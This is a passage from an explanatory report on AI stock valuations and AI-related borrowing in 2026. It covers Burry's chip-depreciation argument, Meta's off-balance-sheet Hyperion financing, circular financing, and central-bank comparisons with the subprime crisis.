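| Jim Covello, Goldman Sachs, June 2024 | 17,700 | +56% | +37% |
| Torsten Slok, Apollo, July 2025 | 20,700 | +33% | +17% |
| Bank of England, October 2025 | 23,000 | +20% | +5% |
| Michael Burry's bets become public, November 2025 | 23,800 | +16% | +1% |

The index would have to fall by another third to return to its level when Grantham gave his warning. But not everyone in the table predicted an early fall. Hartnett called AI a "baby bubble", which suggests that he expected it to grow. Covello doubted that the spending on AI would pay off. He still recommended holding shares in the companies that supplied it, because bubbles can take a long time to burst, and that was good advice for at least two years.

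Hartnett later compared ten bubbles since 1900 and found that they lasted just over two and a half years on average, with an average gain of 244%. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that the AI rally was already in its third year but that the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest companies, had gained only 130%. The average length suggests that the boom would end soon, while the average gain suggests that it could continue. Both averages leave out booms that didn't end badly, because the comparison covered only bubbles.

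Warnings in the middle of 2026 came closer to a peak, at least for chipmakers. Dimon spoke on 27 May, and Lamont's warning appeared in June, when the chip index reached its high. By early December the index had fallen more than a quarter from that high, but it was still about a third above its level at the end of 2025. An investor who sold chip shares at that point would have done better to hold them.

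### Burry and the life of a chip

Burry, whose clients nearly forced him out of his bet against mortgages, later bet against AI companies too. A filing in November 2025 showed that his fund held put options on Nvidia and on Palantir, which sells AI software to governments and companies. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. The options covered shares worth about $1.1 billion but cost far less. Burry said he had paid about $9.2 million for the Palantir options, the most he could lose on them. He had lost patience with the market and was already closing the fund. He told clients that his "estimation of value" was "not in sync with the markets".

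His main argument was about depreciation, the part of an asset's cost that a company counts as an expense each year. He said the hyperscalers were spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years, and estimated that this would understate their expenses by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Suppose a company pays 600 for chips that bring in 250 a year after running costs.

| | Cost spread over six years | Cost spread over three years |
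|---|---|---|
| Depreciation each year | 100 | 200 |
| Reported profit each year | 150 | 50 |
| Loss if the chips are worthless after three years | 300 | 0 |
| Total profit over three years | 150 | 150 |

If the chips last only three years, the company earns 150 in total under either method. But a company that assumes six years at first reports three times as much profit as one that assumes three, so investors who pay 20 times reported profit would pay three times what they should for its shares. If the chips do last six years, the first column is correct and Burry is wrong.

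Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because older chips are still busy. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but conditions in 2026 partly support its claim. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power, and while computing power is that scarce, old chips can still earn money. The argument for depreciating chips faster would be much stronger if there were a surplus of computing power, because owners would switch off the least efficient chips first.

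Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion when Burry's bet became public and $3.6 trillion on 19 November 2026, a fall of 28%, so he was right about the direction. Whether he made money depends on when his options expired and when he sold them, which the filing did not show. The fall also had causes he had not predicted, including the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

### The falls of autumn 2026

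On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, its largest one-day drop in 19 months. Nvidia lost 9%, while Micron and AMD each lost more than 17%, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). The SOX chip index lost a quarter of its value over October and November. It climbed back above 10,000 on 3 December, then fell 6.4% the next day, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026). The Nasdaq closed that day at 24,187, about 12% below its October peak and almost exactly where it had closed on 5 November.

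Some of the news behind these falls would have lowered the shares' fundamental value even without a bubble. In early November, investors feared that newly elected officials would restrict data-centre construction, according to an AFP report cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026). On 4 December, investors learned that OpenAI's revenue was flat, and Nvidia confirmed that its quarterly report would be late and that it had found serious weaknesses in its financial controls. US employers had also cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Nobody can tell from the price alone how much of the fall each piece of news caused.

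AI shares did not fall together. On 4 December, Anthropic rose more than 4% to a record while Nvidia fell almost 8%. One explanation is that investors are becoming more selective and moving money from suppliers to the developers they expect to win. Another is that so few Anthropic shares are available that its price is a poor measure of general opinion.

The size of the falls is not enough to show that a bubble is ending. The chip index had already fallen by 12% in two days at the start of July (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*), and the Nasdaq still reached a new record in October. During the internet boom, the Nasdaq fell by about 30% between July and October 1998. The bubble lasted another 17 months, and by March 2000 the index had risen to more than three and a half times its 1998 low.

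A further fall would not prove that the shares had been overpriced. In the Anthropic example with two equally likely growth rates, the price is fair, but investors still have an even chance of losing more than 60%. Showing that there had been a bubble would require evidence that investors ignored information available at the time, such as the long record of over-optimistic profit forecasts.

If the peak has passed, prices may take a long time to reach bottom. Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* describes research by Stolborg and Greenwood on shares that at least doubled in the six months before their peak and later lost half their value. About a quarter took more than a year after the peak to fall that far.

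## Is AI borrowing like the borrowing before 2008?

A fall in AI share prices would do much more harm if it also left lenders with large losses. A few years ago that was unlikely, because the biggest spenders on AI hardly needed to borrow. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had long had less debt relative to their assets than other US companies. These companies paid for most of their investment with cash from their existing businesses.

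Their spending then outgrew that cash. Suppose a company brings in 150 a year and invests 100, which leaves 50. If it then brings in 160 but raises its investment to 180, it has to find 20 elsewhere, even though it is bringing in more than before. The five largest hyperscalers were set to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined, according to the BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), and this spending was outpacing their earnings.

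The companies could sell new shares instead. In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues thought this would be slow and expensive, because AI share prices were volatile and new shares reduce existing owners' stakes. Anthropic has since raised about $107 billion that way, but the hyperscalers have mostly sold bonds. They issued more than $100 billion in 2025, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The Bank of England expects over $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports.

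The Federal Reserve's figures look much larger. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's November report, borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of AI-related debt by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. AI accounted for about 31% of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6%. The two central banks' percentages can both be right because the Bank of England counted only hyperscalers' bonds and compared them with issuance worldwide, whereas the Fed also counted other AI borrowers and left banks out of the total.

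Private credit funds lend investors' money directly to companies and usually keep the loans until repayment. They have financed many projects that suit bond investors poorly, for example because a new data centre may not get electricity on time. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that these funds had over $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related companies, almost 8% of all the funds' lending, and expected the amount to reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The estimate covers companies in AI, big data and cloud technology, so some of the borrowers may have nothing to do with data centres.

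### Three totals that overlap

In November 2026 three central banks published totals of between $3 trillion and $4 trillion. Most of this money consists of promises to pay later, such as leases on unfinished data centres, and is not debt in the accounting sense.

| Central bank | Total | What it counts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Over $3 trillion | Leases that have not started, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees of what an asset will be worth later | Seven large technology companies |
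| European Central Bank | Over $4 trillion in mid-2026 | Off-balance-sheet commitments | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic |
| Bank of England | Just over $4 trillion | Leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, plus existing debt | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX |

A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay even if it no longer wants the goods. The seven companies the Fed examined had a little over $800 billion of recorded debt in mid-2026, and their other commitments were nearly four times as large. Those commitments have also grown faster than the debt, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Bank of England's total is the only one that includes debt already issued, as *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (EconoTimes,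 2026) explains.

Adding the three totals would count the same promises more than once, since five companies appear in both the European and the British samples. Even a single total may count some money twice. Suppose an AI developer promises to pay a cloud company 100 for computing power, and the cloud company promises to pay 80 to the owner of a data centre. The promises add up to 180, but if the developer pays, the cloud company can use 80 of the 100 to pay the owner.

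The totals are not estimates of losses either. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) makes this point about the British figure. If a company leases a building for 15 years at 2 a year, its commitment is 30. If it stops needing the building after five years and sublets it for 1.5 a year, it loses 0.5 a year for ten years, or 5. It would lose the remaining 20 in rent only if nobody else wanted the building.

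A commitment such as a long lease makes it harder for a company to cut back when demand disappoints, because it has to keep paying, whereas it could stop construction that it was funding from its own cash.

### How Meta built Hyperion without reporting the debt

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is a $27 billion project. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, uses it as an example of how a hyperscaler can keep borrowing off its balance sheet. The arrangement works like this:

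1. A joint venture owns the site. Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, holds 80% of the venture through its funds, and Meta holds the other 20%.
2. The venture borrows by selling bonds. These had an A+ rating, well within investment grade, and yielded 6.58%.
3. The venture spends the money on buildings and long-lived equipment such as power and cooling systems.
4. Meta leases the finished site, and the venture uses the rent to pay its bondholders.
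5. Meta guarantees part of the site's value. If it stops renting and the site has lost too much value, Meta pays the venture up to a fixed limit.

If the venture borrowed the whole $27 billion at 6.58%, the interest would be about $1.8 billion a year. Repaying the principal and interest over 20 years would take about $2.5 billion a year, so the rent would have to be at least that much.

Because Meta owns only a minority of the venture, it does not report the venture's debt as its own. US accounting rules also let a tenant leave a lease off its balance sheet until it starts using the building. Meta said when it announced the deal in October 2025 that the leases would initially run for four years, with options to renew, and that the guarantee would cover the first 16 years of operation. The short leases let Meta leave when they end, and the guarantee gives investors a reason to lend for much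 longer than four years.

The guarantee determines who loses money if Meta leaves. Suppose a similar venture still owes 100 when its tenant moves out, and the tenant has guaranteed the site's value up to a limit of 30.

| Value of the site | Tenant pays | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 |

With a limit of 100, the lenders would never lose anything in this example, and the tenant would be in almost the same position as if it had borrowed the money itself. This is why the BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing".

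### When a supplier's investment comes back as revenue

Chipmakers and hyperscalers also use circular financing, in which they buy stakes in AI developers and smaller cloud companies that then promise to buy chips or computing power from them.

Suppose a chipmaker pays 100 for shares in a developer, and the developer spends the 100 on chips that cost 40 to make. The chipmaker reports revenue of 100 and a profit of 60, but it ends up with 40 less in cash and a stake in the developer. If the chipmaker's shares sell for 18 times its yearly profit, as Nvidia's did in October 2026, and investors expect the sale to recur every year, the deal adds 1,080 to its market value.

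Investors may turn out to be right. If the developer wins enough customers, it can buy next year's chips with its own money. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses a customer and writes off its stake of 100, which turns its profit of 60 into a loss of 40. An outsider who sees only the sale can't tell how much of the demand would exist without the chipmaker's money.

Rising valuations can also add to an investor's profit without bringing in cash. If the developer's next investors pay 50% more per share, the chipmaker's stake rises from 100 to 150, and it may report a gain of 50. The ECB notes in its November review that Alphabet and Amazon have reported income of this kind from their stakes in Anthropic.

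Some chipmakers also guarantee the future value of their chips so that customers can borrow against them. Suppose a small cloud company borrows to buy chips, and the chipmaker guarantees that they will be worth 40 after three years. If a glut reduces their value to 10, the chipmaker owes 30. It would owe similar sums on all its other guarantees at the same time, while also receiving few new orders. AIG's credit default swaps carried the same danger before 2008. Nvidia has far larger profits to absorb such losses than AIG had, but the Fed warns that a downturn could cost companies like it much more than one would expect from their recorded debt.

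### The comparison with subprime

The most detailed official comparison with 2008 is *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), which six economists wrote for the ECB's November review. They found five similarities: obligations that companies do not book as debt, circular revenue, doubtful credit ratings, loans that last longer than the assets they paid for, and leverage outside the banks. Some of these similarities are much closer than others.

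The hidden obligations are similar in form but would reach balance sheets more slowly. In December 2007 Citigroup announced that it would take $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet companies back onto its own books, because those companies could no longer sell their short-term debt. A hyperscaler's commitments fall due as data centres open and leases begin, so the ECB expects the debt to appear on balance sheets "gradually" if earnings disappoint. The ECB also compiled its total from the companies' own filings, whereas officials could not do this for Lehman Brothers in 2008.

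Circular revenue resembles the lending by telephone equipment makers in the late 1990s. Companies such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers the money to buy their equipment, and lost both the loans and the sales when those customers failed. The mortgage market had no close equivalent, and the nearest parallel was easy refinancing, which hid borrowers' financial weakness. In the foreword to the ECB review, the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

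Doubts about ratings are weaker evidence that this borrowing resembles the borrowing before 2008. The ECB notes that investors now demand a larger premium to hold hyperscalers' bonds, perhaps because they trust the ratings less. But the BIS attributed a similar rise in the price of insuring this debt partly to the volume of new bonds. Rating agencies are also much less likely to make an error as large as the one before 2008, because judging a single company with published accounts, such as Microsoft or Amazon, is easier than estimating how many mortgages will default together. Investors' doubts have also shown up in prices early this time, whereas subprime securities had no public price until 2006.

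Private lenders seem less worried than bond investors. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI-related companies paid private lenders 6.2 percentage points more than the benchmark rate, while other borrowers paid 6.1. They thought this was hard to reconcile with the high share prices of AI companies, and that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were too optimistic. That does not quite follow, because a company with an uncertain future can have valuable shares and risky debt at the same time. If it owes 50 and has an even chance of being worth 300 or 40, its shareholders will get 250 or nothing, while its lenders will get 50 or 40.

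Loans that outlast their collateral are a real problem, but a different one from 2008. American homeowners who could wait eventually got their money back, which an owner of old chips cannot expect. A company that borrows 100 at 6% and repays it in equal instalments over ten years still owes 57 after five. If it spent the money on chips that are worthless by then, it has to repay the 57 from other income. Aldasoro and colleagues say that long-term debt suits the long life of data centres, but they also cite a rule of thumb that the equipment inside a data centre makes up three-quarters of its cost. Hyperion's bonds are less exposed to this risk because they paid for the buildings and power supply.

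The closest similarity is leverage outside the banks. As before 2008, much of the borrowing runs through funds and special-purpose companies that regulators supervise less strictly than the banks that lend to them. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, AI project companies, private credit funds and utilities involved in financing AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). A 5% loss on all of it would be about $50 billion, less than JPMorgan Chase alone earned in 2024. That would hurt the banks but should not make people doubt their solvency.

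### Stronger borrowers and slower money

The ECB's list covers only similarities. The differences matter at least as much for whether losses on AI could cause a banking crisis.

| | Before 2008 | AI borrowing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main borrowers | Households, many of them with poor credit or no proof of income | Very profitable companies, along with developers and builders with weaker finances |
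| US household debt | Almost 130% of disposable income in 2006, after a long rise | Falling relative to GDP, and below its historical median |
| Capital | Investment banks with leverage of up to 40 to 1 | Banks' regulatory capital close to record highs |
| Length of funding | Often overnight or a few weeks | Mostly bonds of more than five years, and private loans of 4.7 years on average |
| Collateral | Houses, which last for decades | Chips, which may last three to six years, and buildings, which last much longer |

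The most important difference is how long the loans last. Bear Stearns had to renew up to $70 billion of loans every night. If private lenders have $200 billion outstanding in loans that last 4.7 years on average, roughly a fifth, or $40 billion, comes due each year. A lender who loses confidence in a data centre cannot demand immediate repayment. Longer loans don't prevent losses, but they give borrowers time to cut spending or raise money before they run out of cash.

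The largest borrowers are also financially strong, but not every borrower is. Microsoft can repay its bonds from its software business even if every AI project fails. An AI developer that loses money has no such income, and neither does a small cloud company whose main assets are chips. Lenders to these companies depend on the same forecasts as the shareholders. The BIS adds that the contractors who build data centres have comparatively weak balance sheets.

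Companies' recorded debt looks less worrying than their commitments. The US does not seem to be in Greenwood and colleagues' business red zone, because the ratio of business debt to GDP has been slowly falling, though it is still in the top quarter of its historical range. But the Fed's figure of $3 trillion for commitments is roughly a tenth of annual US output, about as large as the three-year rise in debt that marks the zone. The debt ratio leaves most of that sum out. Adding all of it would be wrong, because it includes payments due many years from now and the historical data never counted such promises. Still, some of the commitments work like debt, so the official ratio probably understates how much companies have borrowed for AI.

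### From "moderate" to a standing worry

In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues described the risks to the economy and the financial system as "moderate", partly because the boom was not unusually large. Investment in data centres and chip factories was about 1% of US GDP in mid-2025. That was similar to the US shale boom of the mid-2010s and half the size of the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom of the 2000s were more than five times as large relative to GDP.

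This comparison soon went out of date. The $732.5 billion that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest in 2026 is a little over 2% of US GDP, although some of it goes abroad or has nothing to do with AI. By November the Fed thought that the pace of investment might soon exceed that of the telecommunications boom of the 1990s. The size of a boom is also a poor predictor of the damage when it ends. Economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average in the year after the earlier booms ended, and it slowed most after the internet boom, one of the smaller ones.

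The BIS, which had warned about shadow borrowing in March, compared AI in June with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the internet boom. Each began with a real invention that attracted more money than it could repay, and each ended in a recession. Like GMO's list of great inventions, the BIS's list leaves out inventions that didn't lead to a bust.

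The BIS also gave a reason for overspending that does not depend on history. If companies believe that only a few of them will dominate the market, they may together spend more than the whole market is worth. Suppose five companies have an equal chance of winning a market worth 300. Each could justify spending 60. But if each spends 70 to improve its chances, the group loses 50 even if the market is worth the full 300. *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* (潇湘, 2026) reports that the ECB gave a similar warning in November, saying that a credit-fuelled boom could leave too much capacity and large losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy.

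*Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), another BIS study of credit structures, noted in October that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were paying for a rising share of the spending. At the Fed's meeting that month, almost all participants discussed the risk that returns on AI would disappoint. In the Fed's survey for its November report, 87% of contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system (Coglianese, 2026, *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*). The worry has become widespread, but people can name a risk without thinking it likely.

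The tone changed partly because the January and October papers give the views of BIS economists, while the June warning came from the BIS itself. But the debt had also grown quickly in the meantime. Fed governor Michael Barr said in November that increasingly complex deals could make it harder to tell who would bear the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

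Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November that hyperscalers' bonds had so far caused only "small and temporary effects" on similar companies' borrowing and no significant effect on government bond yields. She said euro area investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly and held little AI-related debt overall, but that issuance was at an early stage and would probably grow a great deal.

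The Bank of England reported on 26 November that spillovers between markets had been limited and that the UK financial system had been resilient. A week earlier, Nasdaq companies had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a few days. But this only showed how the system handled a fall in share prices. Hyperscalers were still paying their rent and their suppliers, and no large AI borrower had failed, so nobody has yet seen how lenders would react if one did.

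### How a disappointment could spread

Cancelled orders would probably cause the first losses. If hyperscalers decided they had built enough, contractors, chipmakers and power suppliers would lose revenue while still owing money for their own expansion. The clearest sign would be a cut in the hyperscalers' spending plans for the next year, followed by late payments and defaults among builders and small cloud companies. The price of renting chips might fall even earlier, which would show that computing power was no longer scarce.

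A fall in share prices would affect more people than losses on AI debt. US households hold a larger part of their wealth in shares than they did in the late 1990s, so a fall would have a greater effect on their spending. US companies also make up about 64% of a leading index of world shares, so investors abroad would lose money too. Lagarde expects the euro area to be affected mainly through share prices and general market contagion. Weak consumer spending in the months after a large fall, especially among wealthier households, would be a sign that lower share prices were reducing spending.

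Private credit is harder to monitor because the loans have no public price. Most funds lock in their investors' money for four to eight years, but some that sell to the public offer regular withdrawals. By June, several of these had sold assets to meet heavy withdrawal requests, although their contracts did not require it. If more funds did this, borrowers would find it harder to renew their loans. Warning signs include funds limiting withdrawals and borrowers adding interest to their debt instead of paying it in cash.

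These funds could also lose money if AI does well, because it could take customers from the software companies they lend to. Business development companies, US funds that lend mainly to smaller firms, have lent about $115 billion to software companies, a fifth of all their lending, according to *AI disruption in private credit* (2026). By July, AI had not affected the loans. A few large funds have lent to the same companies, so one company's failure could hurt several funds at once. The funds' low leverage should limit how far the losses spread.

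Insurers and pension funds are less directly exposed. The ECB simulated a severe shock to private credit, according to FT中文网's *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*, and found that euro area institutions would lose little on the loans themselves. They would lose more on shares, high-yield bonds and other loans as the shock spread to those markets.

Hedge funds could spread the trouble fastest. Their leverage is the highest since the Fed's records began in 2013, and many use it to hold government bonds. A fund that loses heavily on AI shares may have to sell those bonds to repay its lenders, which would raise governments' borrowing costs. This resembles 2008 more than the other routes do, because repo lenders can withdraw their funding overnight. In November some hedge funds reduced their borrowing and made price swings larger, but the effect on other markets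 was small. Signs that the trouble was spreading this way would be government bonds falling on the same days as AI shares, or repo lenders demanding more collateral for the same loan.

Guarantees would take much longer to cause losses. A hyperscaler that no longer needs a data centre may keep paying rent until its lease runs out, and lenders would learn only then what the site is worth to anyone else. Meta cannot leave Hyperion until four years after its leases begin.
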